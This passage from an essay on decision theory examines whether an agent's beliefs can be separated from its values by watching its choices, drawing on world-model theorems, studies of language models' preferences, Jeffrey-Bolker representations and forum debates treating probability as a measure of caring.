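The errors are less impressive than they look. Richens and colleagues describe them as averages over every combination of state, action and next state. If so, an observer who guessed zero for everything would have an average error of 0.05, because the probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1. The observer did better than that only with agents trained on at least 4,000 steps, and at 4,000 steps the improvement was tiny. The agents' designers had also given them an explicit world model to plan with. The experiment therefore shows that the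 observer can extract a model already known to be there, but it doesn't test whether a model appears in an agent built without one.

### When the reward is fixed

The coin bettor has a single reward, which its designer has made constant in the worlds an observer wants to ask about. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed ten times, and the agent gets the fixed reward unless all ten tosses are tails. The observer asks it to choose between a red button, which succeeds if there are at most k heads, and a blue button, which succeeds if there are more than k. Its choice affects its reward only if there are no heads, and then red always succeeds. So it presses red for every k, and the observer concludes that heads has a probability of zero, as he would with a disbeliever.

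This agent isn't a counterexample to the theorem, because it isn't competent. At k = 0, it accepts a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving the goal when blue would have given it a 1,023 in 1,024 chance. The observer has learned nothing about what the agent knows.

He could learn more by removing the fixed reward and making the agent care about the new goals, much as one remedy for human bettors asks them to imagine other odds. What happens next depends on how the agent got its model:

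- An agent that learned from observations that the coin is fair will switch to red at k = 5, which reveals a probability of one half.
- An agent that really disbelieves in heads will go on pressing red for every k.
- An agent that learned only to predict a constant reward may know nothing about the coin and have to learn about it first. The observer would then measure a belief that the new goals had produced.

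The choice among goals can therefore distinguish indifference, disbelief and ignorance, even though all three agents made the same bets before. But this works only if the designer can replace the reward without changing the model. An observer who can do that has already separated the agent's values from its beliefs by engineering, and needs the agent's choices only to find out what the beliefs are.

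### Agents that randomise or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided their failure rate δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between red and blue would always have half the two buttons' combined chance of success, so it could meet a limit of one half while knowing nothing about the lever. Below that limit, the observer's error still shrinks as the goals get deeper, although the guarantee is weaker than for an agent that never randomises.

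Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. In the lever example, the observer could let the agent choose between making the door open once and having it stay shut s times in a row. The first has a probability of 0.3. The second has a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 if s is 3 and 0.7⁴ = 0.240 if s is 4. The agent therefore bets on the door staying shut when s is 3 and on its opening when s is 4. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomise, the error with such goals shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

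A third extension covers agents that can't see which state they are in. Surprisingly, even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities if it is competent. The goals have no time limit, so the agent can wander at random until it has pulled the lever ten times, though it may never find out that it has achieved its goal. Its only real decision is therefore which button to press first, and it needs the probability to make that decision.

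Cifuentes points out that the result would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing needs no knowledge of the world behind its observations. The theorem might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking a long time. Whether general agents must contain world models therefore depends on which goals an agent has to be competent at to count as general. If none of those goals depends on whether a table is burnt or intact, an agent can be competent at all of them without knowing anything about fire.

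### Language models

Researchers have begun to infer what language models believe and want from their choices, and they face the same difficulty as the husband's observer. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fits one set of numbers for a model's beliefs and another for its utilities. With a realistic amount of data, choices under uncertainty can show quite precisely how strongly the model responds to expected utility, but can still hardly separate its beliefs from its utilities, because a change in one set of numbers can almost cancel a change in the other. The husband's bets fitted several descriptions exactly, but here the cancellation is only approximate, presumably because the same numbers have to fit every choice.

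*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences together with the flaws in its decisions, such as a habit of repeating earlier moves, a failure to plan ahead and occasional lapses. This avoids mistaking a flaw for a preference. But the method makes assumptions about how the game works and how the other player behaves, and doesn't estimate the language model's beliefs about either. If a model refused to share because it wrongly expected its partner to cheat, the estimated preferences could make it look selfish.

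Another approach is to look for beliefs inside the model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models that recommend flights and must learn a user's preferences from the flights he picks. It uses linear probes, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity, to read the models' beliefs about the user, and compares these beliefs and the models' choices with an ideal reasoner's. A probe could in principle find that the coin bettor gives heads a probability of one half, which none of its bets would show. Richens and colleagues agree that probes may find knowledge their own method misses, for example in an agent that knows a lot but plans badly. But they warn that it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent, in the probe or in the two together.

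*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) makes separating beliefs from values a goal of training. A person states the utilities in varying words, and the model has to act on them without changing its underlying belief. The observer of the coin bettor needed this ability, but training on a single reward gives an agent no incentive to develop it.

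## Descriptions that trade beliefs for values

Richens and colleagues could work out what an agent believed about a lever because they already knew what it wanted. In Savage's theory, an observer without that knowledge can fit any positive probabilities to the agent's choices, as long as he adjusts the utilities to match. In the 1960s the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory in which the agent has preferences about everything on which it has an opinion, including its own acts. These preferences give the observer more information, but they still fix the agent's probabilities and utilities only as a pair.

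### Preferences between pieces of news

Jeffrey's agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I take the umbrella". A proposition is true in some worlds and false in others, so we can treat it as an event. The value of a proposition A is the utility the agent expects if A is true:

V(A) = [sum of P(w) × V(w) over the worlds where A is true] ÷ P(A).

This is roughly how welcome the news of A would be. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example thinks it is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it. News of a dry day is then worth 9 to the agent, and news of rain is worth 3. News that it will take the umbrella is worth 7.2, news that it will leave the umbrella is worth 6, and no news is worth 6.6.

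The two acts have the same expected utilities as before, but the other figures depend on how likely the agent thinks it is to take the umbrella. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Levi objected that such probabilities make no sense, while Joyce and Rabinowicz think they are meaningful and often needed in deliberation. These probabilities don't affect the choice, since taking the umbrella is worth 7.2 to the agent whatever they are.

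The mathematician Ethan Bolker studied which rankings have this form. *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honour, gives the main condition, called averaging. If A and B can't both be true, and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must come between them. For instance, no news amounts to "dry or rain", and its value of 6.6 lies between 9 and 3. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) had already supplied the mathematics. With some further conditions, averaging guarantees that each proposition's value is a ratio of two quantities, each of which adds up over incompatible propositions as probability does. One of the further conditions is that any proposition can be split into less probable ones, for example by adding "and a coin lands heads".

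Nobody has preferences between all the propositions they can think of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other rules.

### One ranking, many descriptions

If P and V fit an agent's ranking, so do

P′(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d) and V′(A) = (aV(A) + b) ÷ (cV(A) + d)

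for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is above zero, which keeps the ranking from turning upside down.
- cV(A) + d is above zero for every proposition the agent thinks possible, which keeps its probability positive.
- cV(A) + d equals 1 when A is the proposition that is true in every world, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

(This c is unrelated to the fixed reward in the coin example.) The new probabilities obey the usual rules because P′(A) is c times P(A)V(A) plus d times P(A), and both terms add up over incompatible propositions. If c is zero, the formulas only change the scale of the utilities. A positive c moves probability towards whatever the agent likes, and a negative c does the opposite.

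For example, suppose two equally likely worlds have utilities of 1 and −1, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

| | Better world | Worse world | Either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| V | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| cV + d | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| P′ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| V′ | 0.67 | −2 | 0 |

The agent has become more confident of the better world and more averse to the worse one, but the ranking is the same. This isn't a hard test, because there are only three propositions to rank. The forum writer Abram Demski uses a richer case. A traveller can take a left or a right path. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. With the same a, b, c and d as before, the figures are as follows:

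| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path to the city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |
| Right path to the village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.40 |
| Takes the left path | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.22 |
| Takes the right path | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.4375 | −0.29 |
| Left path to the swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Right path to the bandits | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |

The order is the same in both descriptions, and the traveller goes left. But under P′ he gives Left World a probability of two thirds if he goes left and two sevenths if he goes right. He behaves like someone with no influence over which world he is in, but we have described him as an optimist who takes his choice of path as a sign that the path is good.

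A reader asked Demski how a choice could be correlated with a hidden fact in this way. Demski replied that the result is strange but follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms, and that using axioms like Savage's, which rule it out, is cheating. That seems too harsh, because we can reject the second description if we know that the traveller doesn't think his choice tells him anything about the world. But to know that, we must already know something about his beliefs.

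### What the ranking reveals

The ranking does put some limits on the agent's probabilities. Suppose A, B and C are incompatible, and the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C". If it thought A at least as likely as B, it would prefer "A or C", so every description that fits must make B likelier than A. For example, the probabilities could be 0.1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, with utilities of 10, 8 and 0. Then "B or C" is worth about 5.3 and "A or C" is worth 2.5.

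If two propositions are equally welcome, the transformation multiplies both their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio between them is fixed. If a proposition is exactly as welcome as no news, the multiplier is 1 and its probability can't change. An ordinary coin on which nothing depends lands heads with probability one half in every description, as Ramsey would have hoped. If two propositions aren't equally welcome, even which one is more likely may depend on the description, as in the example of the two worlds.

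The transformation also can't reduce a positive probability to zero, because the multiplier cV + d must stay positive, but it can bring the probability very close to zero. With c at 0.998 in the example of the two worlds, the worse world has a probability of 0.001 and a utility of −500. We can describe the same agent either as thinking that a mild misfortune is as likely as not, or as being almost certain that it will escape a terrible one.

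All this freedom disappears if the agent's utilities have no limit in either direction. Suppose learning nothing new has value 0, so that d is 1. Even if c is only 0.01, a proposition with a value below −100 would get a negative probability. A smaller positive c would still give negative probabilities to worse propositions, and a negative c would give them to very good ones. So c has to be zero, and the probabilities are unique. But unlimited utilities cause other problems, because a gamble may then have an infinite expected value.

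Even those probabilities are unique only if we combine them with utilities in the usual way. *realism and representations in decision theory* gives other numbers that would do, such as 9p + 1 in place of p. This runs from 1 to 10, and an agent that subtracts 1 from it before multiplying by the utilities will make the same choices. That is much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the paper also gives a wavy function that turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.6, and this would fit the agent's behaviour just as well if a suitably odd rule combined it with utilities.

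### The coin bettor's ranking

Unlike Savage's theory, Jeffrey's can tell the agent with the fixed reward on heads from the agent that disbelieves in heads. Suppose the reward is fixed at 0 on heads, and on tails the agent gets 1 if it accepted the bet and 0 if it refused. Before deciding, it thinks it is as likely to accept as to refuse. Let A be "the coin lands tails and I accept", which has a probability of 0.25 and a value of 1. Then

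V(heads or A) = (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1) ÷ 0.75 = 1/3.

The agent would much rather learn A than "heads or A". The disbeliever gives heads a probability of zero, so it values both at 1. No choice of a, b, c and d can turn one agent into the other.

But neither agent can choose between A and "heads or A", because that would require influencing the coin. Each can only accept or refuse, and by Theorem 13 they still rank those two options the same way. So the observer has to ask which news the agent would rather hear and trust the answer, as he had to trust the husband's answers about imaginary odds.

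Even then, the observer may not learn much about the agent's probability for heads. Assuming the agent's ranking is rich enough for Bolker's theorem, the transformation allows any probability above zero and below two thirds. The observer can therefore rule out disbelief but can't confirm that the agent thinks the coin is fair. If the designer had fixed the reward on heads at 0.5, which is what the agent expects on tails, heads would be as welcome as no news, and the ranking would fix the agent's probability for heads at one half. The same sort of balance between heads and tails removed the bettor's reason to tamper with the coin.

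### Belief and value as two measures

*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* recounts Vladimir Nesov's observation that two probability functions can replace a probability and a utility. We choose a scale on which every utility is positive and the average is 1. For the two equally likely worlds, this turns the utilities of 1 and −1 into 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each by its world's probability gives Q = (0.75, 0.25). These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so Q obeys the rules of probability. The value of a proposition A is now Q(A) ÷ P(A), and evidence changes Q by the same rule as P.

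Nesov called Q "shouldness". It is also the P′ of our example with two worlds, so the measure that combines belief with value in one description serves as pure belief in the other. Because ranking propositions from the highest Q ÷ P down is the same as ranking them from the lowest P ÷ Q up, we can treat Q as the agent's probability and P ÷ Q as a measure of how bad things are. Nesov concluded that choosing a prior already settles half of an agent's preferences, so nobody can fully justify a prior without considering values.

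Demski, developing an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, draws each proposition as an arrow. Its horizontal component is the proposition's probability, and its vertical component is the probability times the utility. If A and B are incompatible, laying their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". The agent prefers propositions with steeper arrows. Changing the description changes only the axes, which Demski takes to suggest that probability and utility mean nothing in isolation.

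One reader was suspicious because any number can be written as a ratio, and we could call the denominator "probability" whether or not it had anything to do with belief. Another remarked that nothing follows, since any ranking survives relabelling. But the numerator and denominator must each add up over incompatible propositions, and few pairs of functions do that while matching a given ranking. The example of the agent that preferred "B or C" to "A or C" showed that we can learn something definite about probabilities from such a ranking. Demski's conclusion also goes further than the mathematics supports, because although the ranking alone may not separate belief from value, an agent can have features besides its ranking.

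### Why divide preferences at all?

If the same preferences can be divided in many ways, it is odd that people are so sure they have separate beliefs and values. Wei Dai's *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* splits this puzzle into two questions. One is why our preferences have a form that allows any such division. An agent that maximises expected utility values what happens in each world separately, but someone could have preferences that don't work this way. Suppose a woman will get a piece of fruit whichever way a coin lands, and she cares only about getting the same kind of fruit in both cases. An apple on heads is then good if she would have had an apple on tails, and bad if she would have had an orange. No utilities for apples and oranges could describe this. Her preferences needn't be circular, so Dai doubts the usual argument that other people could drain her of money through a series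 of trades.

Dai's other question is why we divide our preferences into beliefs and values the way we do. The question matters because people think beliefs can be mistaken but are much less willing to say that about values. When Nesov replied that the choice of representation doesn't change behaviour, Dai gave a counterexample, Yudkowsky's proposal for an artificial agent that would work out what humanity wants by correcting people's false beliefs and leaving their values largely alone. If the boundary between beliefs and values is arbitrary, then what the agent corrects is arbitrary too.

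Dai offers two tentative answers. The first is that a mind with one probability function and a fixed utility has to update only one set of numbers when it learns something, while with Nesov's two measures it would have to update both. The second is that if two people start from the same probabilities and differ only in their utilities, one can tell the other her conclusions without repeating all the evidence behind them. Evolution may therefore have favoured people who shared a prior and differed only in their values. The second answer seems better, since it explains why we can adopt beliefs from people whose aims we don't share.

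Others doubted that beliefs and values are really separate. Two readers argued about a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker whenever it barks. One said the dog learns that barking brings pain but dislikes pain exactly as much as before, so only its beliefs have changed. The other suggested that the dog's brain may simply weaken the connections that lead to barking. This weakening could count as a change in belief or in value, and there may be nothing in the brain that determines which.

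### Probability as a measure of caring

Some people go further and say that the probability of a world is just how much one cares about it. *What does probability really mean* reports the impression that many users of the forum LessWrong see probability as a "measure of caring", but expresses reservations about this.

Garrabrant defends the view in an imaginary conversation. One speaker thinks that every mathematically possible world exists, and that none is more real or more likely than another. He cares more about worlds with simple laws, so he plans mainly for them. Someone who thought simple worlds were more probable and cared about all worlds equally would make the same plans, because only the product of probability and utility affects a choice.

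Caring about a world is different from wanting to be in it. If Garrabrant knows that a coin lands heads nine times in ten, he cares nine times as much about the futures with heads as about the futures with tails. He would rather win a dollar if it lands heads than if it lands tails, but he doesn't hope for heads. Someone asked him why he didn't walk into a casino and care very hard about winning. Caring only about the worlds where he wins would make him bet more, but it wouldn't make the worlds where he loses any rarer.

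Garrabrant doesn't extend this view to mathematics. Someone who hasn't worked out the ten-thousandth digit of π still gives each possible digit an ordinary probability, because they are unsure about a fact that is the same in every world. So even on his account, some degrees of belief are not degrees of caring.

### If God speaks tomorrow

One of Garrabrant's readers applied the view to an extreme case. A person could care only about worlds where God will speak to him from the heavens tomorrow at 14:15, and could then treat this as certain. The reader found the result unsatisfying but had no compelling argument against it.

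Suppose such a man owns a house worth £200,000, and a neighbour offers him a bet in which he wins £1 if God speaks and loses the house if not. He gives weight only to worlds where God speaks, so the bet is worth £1 to him and he takes it. Someone certain that God would speak would also take it. So would an atheist who thought there was a one in a billion chance of God speaking, but who assigned the same utility to every outcome in worlds where God stayed silent.

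Like the coin bettor with the fixed reward, the atheist still has a true probability for the worlds he ignores. According to Garrabrant, the man who cares only about God's speaking has no probability for a world separate from how much he cares about it, so on this view ignoring a world and disbelieving in it are the same thing.

At 14:16 the next day the man has heard nothing. Of the worlds he cares about, the only ones that match his experience are those where God spoke and he didn't hear it, so he books a hearing test. The coin bettor paid to repair its camera for the same reason.

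Even a better prize wouldn't reveal a hidden doubt. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) looks for a prize that is worth the same in every world. Money is not, so he suggests a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. A person who is indifferent between getting the planet if hyperinflation happens and getting it if a random draw with a 10 per cent chance succeeds gives hyperinflation a probability of 10 per cent. The planet would also reveal the beliefs of Aumann's husband, provided he still cared about strangers after his wife's death. But the man waiting for God would prefer the planet to appear if God speaks, unless the draw was certain to succeed, because his weights apply to planets as well as to houses. Matolcsi finds other cases where the planet fails. In a bet on how many alien civilisations exist, for example, one more happy planet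 may add less value where there are already many.

### Evidence and caring

An obvious objection is that evidence should change what we believe but not what we care about. A woman who sees dark clouds rightly becomes more confident that it will rain, but it would be strange if the clouds made her care less about possible worlds where the sky is clear.

The best reply is that her caring doesn't change. Evidence changes which worlds her choice can affect. Suppose she gives these weights to four kinds of world:

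| | Dark clouds | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dry | 0.1 | 0.5 |

As before, an umbrella is worth 6 to her in the rain and −2 in the dry. Her choice on seeing dark clouds makes no difference in the worlds with a clear sky, so taking the umbrella is worth 0.3 × 6 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and she takes it. On seeing a clear sky she leaves it at home, because taking it would be worth 0.1 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.4. She would make the same choices if she had raised her probability of rain to three quarters on seeing dark clouds or lowered it to one sixth on seeing a clear sky, but here she keeps all the weights she started with.

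This reply accounts for learning, but it puts no limit on the starting weights. Matolcsi says that if someone told him there was a 50 per cent chance of Bigfoot standing in the next room, he wouldn't treat the claim as a matter of taste. Garrabrant can explain part of this, because most beliefs follow from others, and a person who generally expects rooms to be like those he has already seen has made a mistake about Bigfoot by his own standards. But if the 50 per cent is the person's starting weight, Garrabrant has to say that the person isn't wrong.

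The ordinary view of probability has much the same difficulty, since it also needs starting probabilities. A popular remedy gives more probability to worlds that a shorter computer program can describe, but Matolcsi points out that a world with Bigfoot next door has a very short program in some programming languages.

In a later essay, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi accepts that the weights express what he cares about but rejects Garrabrant's preference for simplicity. He puts only about 0.1 per cent of his caring on simple worlds, and the rest on worlds with other qualities, such as drama, beauty and justice. He still acts mostly as if the world were simple, because the world he has seen looks orderly. The most dramatic possible world would probably have dragons, and objects in it wouldn't all fall at the same rate. He guesses that only about a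 thousandth of his other concerns depend on what people do in worlds that look as orderly as ours, and he divides this by four because the connection seems contrived. This leaves about 0.025 per cent for those concerns and 0.1 per cent for simple worlds, so simple worlds account for 80 per cent of what his choices can affect. Further considerations raise this to about 99 per cent. He admits that the numbers are more or less made up, but they show how strongly evidence can affect the choices of someone whose caring never changes.

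Matolcsi also thinks Garrabrant's weights already include evidence. People find simplicity attractive partly because they have seen physics succeed. If a voice from a burning bush announced that this was the most just of all possible worlds and gave a good explanation of evil, someone who cared only about mathematically simple worlds would have to walk away. Matolcsi regards this as a reason to start with broader weights and let experience narrow them. The man waiting for God has no broader weights, so nothing he hears at 14:15 could teach him anything about God.

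### A person who keeps losing

The other objection is that this man will predictably fail. By tomorrow evening he will have lost his house. If he moves his hopes to the next day and finds another neighbour, he will lose whatever he has left. Someone who imagined being altered to care mostly about worlds where he wins the lottery said he would expect to be bitterly surprised by every draw.

Garrabrant's position allows a consistent answer. The man fails only in worlds where God is silent, and those worlds have no weight for him. In the worlds he cares about, he wins his pound and keeps his house. When we predict that he will fail, we are using our own weights. We neglect some worlds too. If gravity stopped tomorrow, everyone who had relied on it would be harmed, and we don't think less of them for ignoring the possibility.

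Evolution can also explain why there are so few people like him. In worlds like ours, people who planned only for miracles would have left fewer descendants than people whose weights suit a regular world. But this doesn't show that our weights are better than his, and it relies on a history that he has no reason to care about.

The answer also has a moral drawback. If a low probability is a low degree of caring, then thinking a complicated world improbable means caring less about the people in it. One of Garrabrant's readers couldn't accept this, because he would want to help those people as much as anyone. Dai suggested counting copies instead. If each world runs on an endless string of binary digits, and a simple world needs 20 fewer digits to specify than a complicated one, then about a million times as many strings produce it. Someone could then care equally about everybody and still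 give most of their attention to simple worlds. However, infinitely many strings produce each world, so "a million times as many" already assumes a way of measuring them. Garrabrant agrees with the suggestion but says that he has chosen this measure too.

The answer also makes it harder to learn from other people. On Garrabrant's view, Aumann's devastated husband isn't mistaken about the worlds where his wife dies, nor is he hiding a more accurate probability. If he is a surgeon, his wife would do better to ask how many of his last hundred patients survived and apply her own weights to that number.
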